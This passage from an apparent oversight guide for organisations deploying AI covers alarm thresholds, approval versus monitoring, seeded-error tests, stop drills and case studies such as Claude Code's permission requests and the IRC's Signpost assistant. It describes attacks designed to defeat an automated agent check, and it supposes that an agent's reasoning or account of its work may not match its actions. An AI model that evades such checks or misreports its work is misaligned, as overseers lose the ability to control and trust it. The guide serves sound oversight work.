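| Flags 80% of errors and 2% of correct choices | 40 | 199 | 10 | 17% | 12 hours |
| Stricter: flags 60% and 0.5% | 30 | 50 | 20 | 38% | 4 hours |
| More sensitive: flags 90% and 5% | 45 | 498 | 5 | 8% | 27 hours |
| First alarm, but only 0.1% of queries go astray | 8 | 200 | 2 | 4% | 10 hours |

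The stricter alarm is the better choice for an organisation with one monitor, even though it misses twice as many errors as the first. In six hours, the monitor can check 120 of the first alarm's 239 flags and will find about 20 errors. With the stricter alarm, the same person can check all 80 flags, find 30 errors and have two hours left. With two monitors, the first alarm is better, since they can check nearly all its flags and find about 40 errors. The organisation should decide how many flags its staff can check properly before it sets the threshold. These comparisons assume that a proper check always recognises an error, which is optimistic.

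The last row shows why an alarm can become less reliable when the tool improves. The tool makes a fifth as many errors, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, so the monitor checks about 26 alarms for each real error. Someone who has closed 25 false alarms in a row is likely to close the next one too quickly. The organisation should review the threshold whenever it updates the tool.

Many false alarms have the same cause, so fixing that cause can often remove them without missing more errors. Perhaps 80 of the 199 false alarms come from the word "transfer", which staff use both for bank payments and for moving to another office. Correcting the rule that flags this word would leave 159 alarms, a quarter of them true. The monitor should have time to look for such causes and someone to report them to.

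The alarm threshold matters less if receiving teams can return a wrong query with one click, because they will then catch many of the errors that set off no alarm. A tool that sends letters to families lacks this second check, since a family may not know that the letter is wrong.

### Approving and monitoring AI agents

AI agents make both kinds of review harder. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. Users who have to approve each one soon stop reading the requests, but without approvals they may not know what the agent is doing. Much of the evidence on how people handle this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and changes files. For a long time, it asked for permission by default, which leads to "approval fatigue", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

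Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

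An automated check for actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding the testers' judgement would have helped very little, since they rejected only six of the commands the check allowed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interrupting anyone. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so programmers protecting their own work might well do better. But even if those programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

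People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some may reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading it. An organisation could therefore ask staff to approve an agent's plan and its few irreversible steps, and let the rest go ahead under monitoring.

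Experienced users already seem to be moving from approving an agent's actions to monitoring it and stepping in. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By around 750 sessions, that share is over 40%, according to Blockchain News, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. The figures don't show whether users interrupted soon enough to prevent harm, or whether they were only changing their minds about the task. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

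In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many customers. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Even after improvements, the check missed 7% of a set of attacks that testers had designed to defeat it, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary government guidance published in January 2026, recommends a similar division. It says organisations should limit in advance what an agent can do, and require a person's approval at defined checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. They should also check regularly that the human oversight still works. An aid office could also make an agent pause after 20 changes in an hour until somebody has looked at them.

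The reasoning that AI models write out as they work is becoming a less reliable signal of what they will do, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alarm should therefore respond to the agent's actions, such as the number of records it has changed, and the office should take that number from the database's log rather than the agent's account of its work.

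### Checking that the monitor is prepared and able to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for noticing a problem and two for intervening. Checking such an arrangement against them can reveal its weak point before it fails. The table applies them to the routing tool, with the stricter alarm, and to the Uber car.

| Condition | Routing tool | Uber test car |
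|---|---|---|
| The right information is available in time | The monitor sees returned queries, word-check alarms and hourly totals | The pedestrian was in view, but the software gave no useful warning |
| The monitor can detect it | There are about 80 alarms a day, and the monitor takes regular breaks | The operator was looking at her phone, and nobody was checking |
| The monitor interprets it correctly | The screen shows why the alarm went off, with examples of past errors | She had about one second to understand what she saw |
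| The monitor is able to act, with the authority, skill and willingness to do so | The monitor may stop the tool without asking, and has practised doing it | She had the authority and the training to take the wheel |
| The intervention is feasible | A staffed inbox takes over, and queries can move back | Braking could have prevented the crash until about two seconds before impact |

All five conditions have to hold. The operator of the Uber car had working brakes and the authority to use them, but she wasn't looking at the road. In an office, a monitor may see every error but have to wait for a manager's permission to stop the tool.

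Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single outputs from oversight of the system as a whole. The routing monitor can move a query but probably can't retrain the tool, so somebody else has to study several weeks of errors and get the causes fixed. Someone may also need to check that the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual duties. One person can hold more than one of these roles. The monitor needs to know whom to tell about a problem that moving queries won't solve.

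They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This helped them find gaps on paper, but they did not test whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm. Like Baum and Laux, they think AI agents may need limits set in advance, especially where many agents interact.

In the hiring case, the template showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The routing tool could easily have the same weakness if its alarms go to a mailbox shared by six supervisors. Each shift needs one named monitor and a named backup to cover that person's lunch break.

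## Testing the review and changing from one kind to the other

An organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, both to find out whether its present review works and to decide whether a use of AI could safely move from approval to monitoring. A rota with a named monitor, or a rule that a caseworker approves every refusal, establishes only who is responsible for catching errors.

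### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The aid office could take 60 old cases with known answers and alter the drafts, putting a misspelt name in some, last year's income in others and a misapplied eligibility rule in the rest. The mix should resemble the tool's real mistakes, because reviewers catch swapped digits far more often than misapplied rules, and a test full of typing errors would overstate how well they review.

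Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. The software must hold a test case even if a reviewer approves it, or the test will send a false refusal to a real family. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't disrupt the operators' work or affect anyone outside, and recording how accurately and quickly the operators respond.

Too many seeded errors would make reviewers more alert than usual. Suppose five caseworkers in an office approve 300 cases a day, about six of which contain a real mistake. Adding three seeded errors a day seems tolerable, and the office would have 60 seeded errors after 20 working days.

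### Reviewing a random sample again

Seeded errors only test for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a second person should decide a random sample of finished cases from the original documents, without seeing the tool's answer or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person should check the evidence, since the second reviewer may be wrong. This also finds cases where the tool's draft was correct and the first reviewer introduced an error.

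The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate, and wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes. The number of cases matters more than the percentage. At the aid office, 10% gives 600 cases in 20 working days, but in a programme with 40 cases a month it gives four, which is too few to learn much from. Where staff monitor a tool, the sample must also include outputs that set off no alarm.

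### Time per case and the override rate

Time per case is easy to record and mainly useful for finding approvals made too quickly for a real review. If a proper review takes six minutes, a caseworker who approves a refusal in eight seconds hasn't read the papers. An average can hide this, because ten cases at eight seconds and ten at twelve minutes average about six minutes. The office should look at the spread of times and at how often reviewers approve a case without opening the documents.

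The override rate is even easier to misread. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 drafts and override ten, so both report an override rate of 1%. If the tool made 12 mistakes in the first office and 100 in the second, and reviewers caught ten in each, the first office sent out two wrong letters and the second sent out 90.

Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* includes the EDPS's example of an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal power to change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That low rate would be reassuring if the algorithm was nearly always right, but operators may also leave results unchanged because they fear the consequences of changing them or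 assume that the system is more likely to be right.

The override rate is informative when read alongside the results for seeded errors. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% while reviewers still catch the same share of seeded errors, the tool has probably improved or the cases have become easier. If reviewers also catch a smaller share, they have probably stopped checking.

### Stop drills for monitors

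A monitor needs a different test, because a monitor also has to stop the system and clean up afterwards. For the tool that routes 10,000 staff queries a day, a tester could send fake pay queries from dummy accounts during the lunch break and make the tool send them to IT. Suppose the fault begins at 12:10, and the backup monitor notices it at 12:35 and stops the tool at 12:45. If a real fault affected every query, about 730 would go to the wrong team in those 35 minutes. If staff can move 200 an hour back to the right team, the repair takes nearly four hours, which is acceptable on most days but not on the morning of the payroll deadline.

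In a drill, the monitor should actually press the stop button, on a quiet day that managers have agreed in advance. This is the only way to learn whether queries already in the pipeline also stop, and whether anyone is staffing the inbox that is supposed to take over. Some drills should take place at night or during a shift change, when a real fault would do the most damage.

Drills are better at exposing faults than at proving reliability. A monitor who fails about a quarter of the time could still pass ten drills in a row.

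### What a clean result proves

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors. If their true miss rate for such errors were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 5% is about the highest true miss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence.

After n independent trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless n is small, p is close to 3/n.

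| Result | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 12 seeded errors, all caught | 22% missed |
| 60 seeded errors, all caught | 5% missed |
| 60 seeded errors, one missed | 8% missed |
| 60 seeded errors, three missed | 12% missed |
| 300 outputs, no harmful error | 1% harmful |
| 1,000 outputs, no harmful error | 0.3% harmful |
| 3,000 outputs, no harmful error | 0.1% harmful |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But an office that has sent 1,000 messages without a harmful one could still send 150 harmful ones among the 50,000 it sends the next year. The top row matters when several people share a test. If five caseworkers each catch 12 out of 12 errors, the team has a good result, but any one of them might still miss a fifth of the errors in later work.

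The calculation assumes independent trials. Sixty copies of the same mistake are closer to one trial than to 60, and 1,000 messages from a single quiet week are weak evidence about the week after a flood. An overall result can also be weak evidence about a minority. If 100 of the 1,000 clean messages were in a second language, the harmful rate in that language could be as high as 3%.

The people who check a sample can also miss errors. If they recognise only 60% of harmful errors, finding none in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a harmful error rate of 0.5%. An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence that harmful errors are rare.

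### Moving a permitted use from approval to monitoring

Suppose the aid office has approved every appointment message for a year, and no rule or sound recommendation requires it to keep doing so. Before it lets the tool send messages without approval, it should know the error rate of the tool's unedited drafts. A year of correct messages doesn't reveal that rate, because caseworkers may have corrected hundreds of drafts before they were sent.

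The office therefore has a second person check 1,000 original drafts. Eight have a slightly wrong time, and none has a harmful error, which the office defined beforehand as one that would make a family miss a registration deadline. The office should also have set its limits beforehand, such as fewer than 2% wrong times and no harmful errors, with a separate sample for each language. A manager who sets limits after seeing the results tends to choose ones the tool has already met.

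The office next runs a trial in which 10% of messages go out without approval. McElhinney and colleagues also recommend a small pilot before full deployment. The messages are picked at random so that caseworkers can't give the tool only easy ones, and somebody checks all of them the same day. At 1,000 messages a week, a four-week trial covers 400 messages. Even if none is harmful, the true rate of harmful messages could still be 0.75%, so the trial adds little to what the office already knew about errors. It does test things the drafts couldn't, such as whether the alarms work and whether families reply with questions that nobody is there to answer.

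The office also needs a working way to undo mistakes. It can test this when there is a real change, such as a new room or a cancelled clinic, by sending 50 families a correction and counting how many confirm it in time. If only 30 do, a correction may fail to reach 40% of the people who get a wrong message.

Finally, one named person should decide whether to relax the review, and should record the evidence, the limits and a date for reconsidering the decision. It's better if the savings don't go to that person's own budget. Any monitor on shift should be able to restore approval without asking.

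After the change, the office no longer gets the caseworkers' corrections, which had let it measure the tool's errors without extra work, so it has to keep checking a random sample. It also needs enough trained people to go back to approval. If it has moved all five caseworkers to other jobs, going back would create a queue.

### Events that send a use back to approval

The evidence for monitoring applies to a specific model, the data it is used on and the people it is used for. When any of these changes, the count of clean outputs restarts from zero. The events below overlap with SAFE AI's triggers for reassessing a tier, but here they lead to an immediate change in the kind of review. The responses are suggestions.

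| Event | Why the earlier evidence may not hold | What to do at once |
|---|---|---|
| A model update | The new version may make different mistakes | Stay on the old version, or approve outputs until the new one passes the old tests and a fresh sample |
| New data | The tool may misread a source it has never handled | Approve outputs that use the new source |
| A new group affected | The samples contained few or none of these people | Approve that group's outputs, and test with people who speak its language |
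| Complaints | The people affected may see errors that staff can't | Check similar outputs, and restore approval if complaints share a cause |
| An incident | The harm that the limits were meant to prevent has happened | Stop the tool, correct what it sent, and require approval until a fix has passed its tests |

An update that changes the system's logic can also make reviewers' earlier training obsolete, so the EDPS advises re-evaluating the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. Caseworkers who have learnt that the tool confuses two villages will keep checking for that, and may not notice that the new version sometimes drops the word "not". The organisation can respond only to updates it knows about, so its contract should require the supplier to announce them.

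Some changes are too small to justify a full restart. If the office corrects its telephone number in a fixed greeting, a quick check is enough. An ordinary model update can be tested on 300 stored past cases within a day or two, though an error rate of up to 1% could go undetected even if the model passes every case.

McElhinney and colleagues want repeated community concerns to lead to a formal decision on whether to adjust, pause or stop a system, and they would give the affected communities authority to require a pause. This is useful when staff see only the dashboard. A family whose relatives all received the wrong date may notice a pattern before the office finds it in its sample.

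### The International Rescue Committee's assistant

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation separate from the ICRC, has publicly described how it kept human approval for one AI tool and later let other AI agents answer people directly. It leads Signpost, a digital information service for people in crises. Signpost has reached 20 million people, nearly 591,000 of them through one-to-one guidance from moderators, many of whom are displaced themselves.

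In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Annan (2026) describes how the IRC ran the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya while moderators and protection officers scored its answers. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, a person reviewed every response, and the most sensitive questions never reached the model. In their own account, IRC staff report that drafts met quality standards about 75% of the time and that productivity rose by nearly 70%.

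Moderators answered questions faster even with the approval step in place. A 70% rise would take a moderator from 40 answers a day to 68, so the review did not cancel the tool's benefit. However, the speed figure is based on staff reports, and the published results don't include the share of bad drafts that moderators caught.

The pass rate also doesn't measure accuracy. Annan lists three standards, which are whether an answer was safe, client-centred and trauma-informed. Signpost's quality framework adds "managing expectations", after protection officers noticed the chatbot giving people orders. The team considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that it partly overlapped with the existing categories. A draft could therefore fail for being bossy, and a kind, clear reply with an outdated shelter address could conceivably pass, so we can't use the 77% to work out how many people the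 assistant would have harmed.

The IRC concluded that it needed systems that recognise their own limits and answer directly "only when proven reliable". Signpost planned to put this into practice in 2025 with standards for when the AI should defer to a moderator and a go/no-go test for direct answers. One version of its roadmap listed this work as about 32% complete. Signpost also planned an automatic evaluator to cut staff scoring time by 80%. The evaluator would also need to be tested with seeded errors, since it could miss the same kinds of errors as the assistant.

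Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) describes a pilot, started in Mexico in July 2026, in which an AI agent has since begun to answer some messages directly. Messages arrive in a shared queue, where the agent tags the topic and assesses the risk. Sometimes it replies and flags the conversation for a person to check later, which is monitoring. If a case is too sensitive, it passes the message to a person at once. Before the launch, the IRC ran simulations and deliberate attacks on the system, tested the message sorting until it worked reliably in the test environment, and had specialists train the agent to recognise distress.

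This was worth trying because replies used to take hours or days. Most people now get a first answer in under ten seconds. One family that had just arrived in Mexico City with nowhere to sleep found a place in a shelter the same day.

The published evidence that the agent is reliable is much thinner than the evidence for keeping approval in the earlier test. Cisco, which funds Signpost, reports the stages of testing but no pass mark or error rate. Another funder's summary, *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, lists 9,202 people served in 11 countries and 99% uptime, but a system can be running and still give wrong answers. The IRC says it is rigorously evaluating its agents and publishes what it learns, so better figures may follow. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the agent met the IRC's own condition.

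The most useful missing figure is how often the agent answers a message it should have passed on. The IRC could measure this by planting test messages in which the danger is easy to overlook, such as one from a woman who asks for the office's opening hours and whether her husband can see that she wrote. Even if the agent passed on all of 300 varied test messages, it might still miss up to 1% of such messages. The miss rate matters even more for Sarah, an agent the IRC launched in May to coach survivors of human trafficking towards employment through structured chats (IRC, 2026).

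### Why a good record does not remove the need for approval

Suppose the aid office's cash tool has proposed 1,000 refusals and a careful second review finds none of them harmful. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the office can't rely on this record to let the tool send refusals by itself, because the article contains no exception for accurate systems.

Where no law applies, the record is still consistent with a harmful error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 20,000 refusals could wrongly leave 60 families without money for food. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 independent refusals without a harmful error, all made under the same version of the tool.

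In many of the uses that need approval, errors also leave little trace, as when a household is missing from a cash list. A count of known mistakes will not include these errors, so the record looks best for the uses where monitoring is least effective.

Short trials can also miss effects on the people who make the decisions. The UK Home Office has tested AI tools that summarise asylum interviews and find relevant policy for caseworkers. According to Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* (2026), an opinion piece, the tools saved time, but some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and small trials may not reveal wider effects on decisions. For example, a caseworker who reads summaries for two years may gradually stop looking for what the summaries leave out.

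A use can come off the list if the reason for listing it disappears, for example because Parliament changes the law or the organisation changes what the output does. If the office first pays every household enough to live on and uses the tool only to assign a small extra grant, a wrong refusal does much less damage and staff can correct it the following week. The office should treat this as a different use and decide its tier afresh. Anyone who wants to remove an entry that is based on a judgement about harm has to show that somebody would notice a wrong output and could correct it in time.
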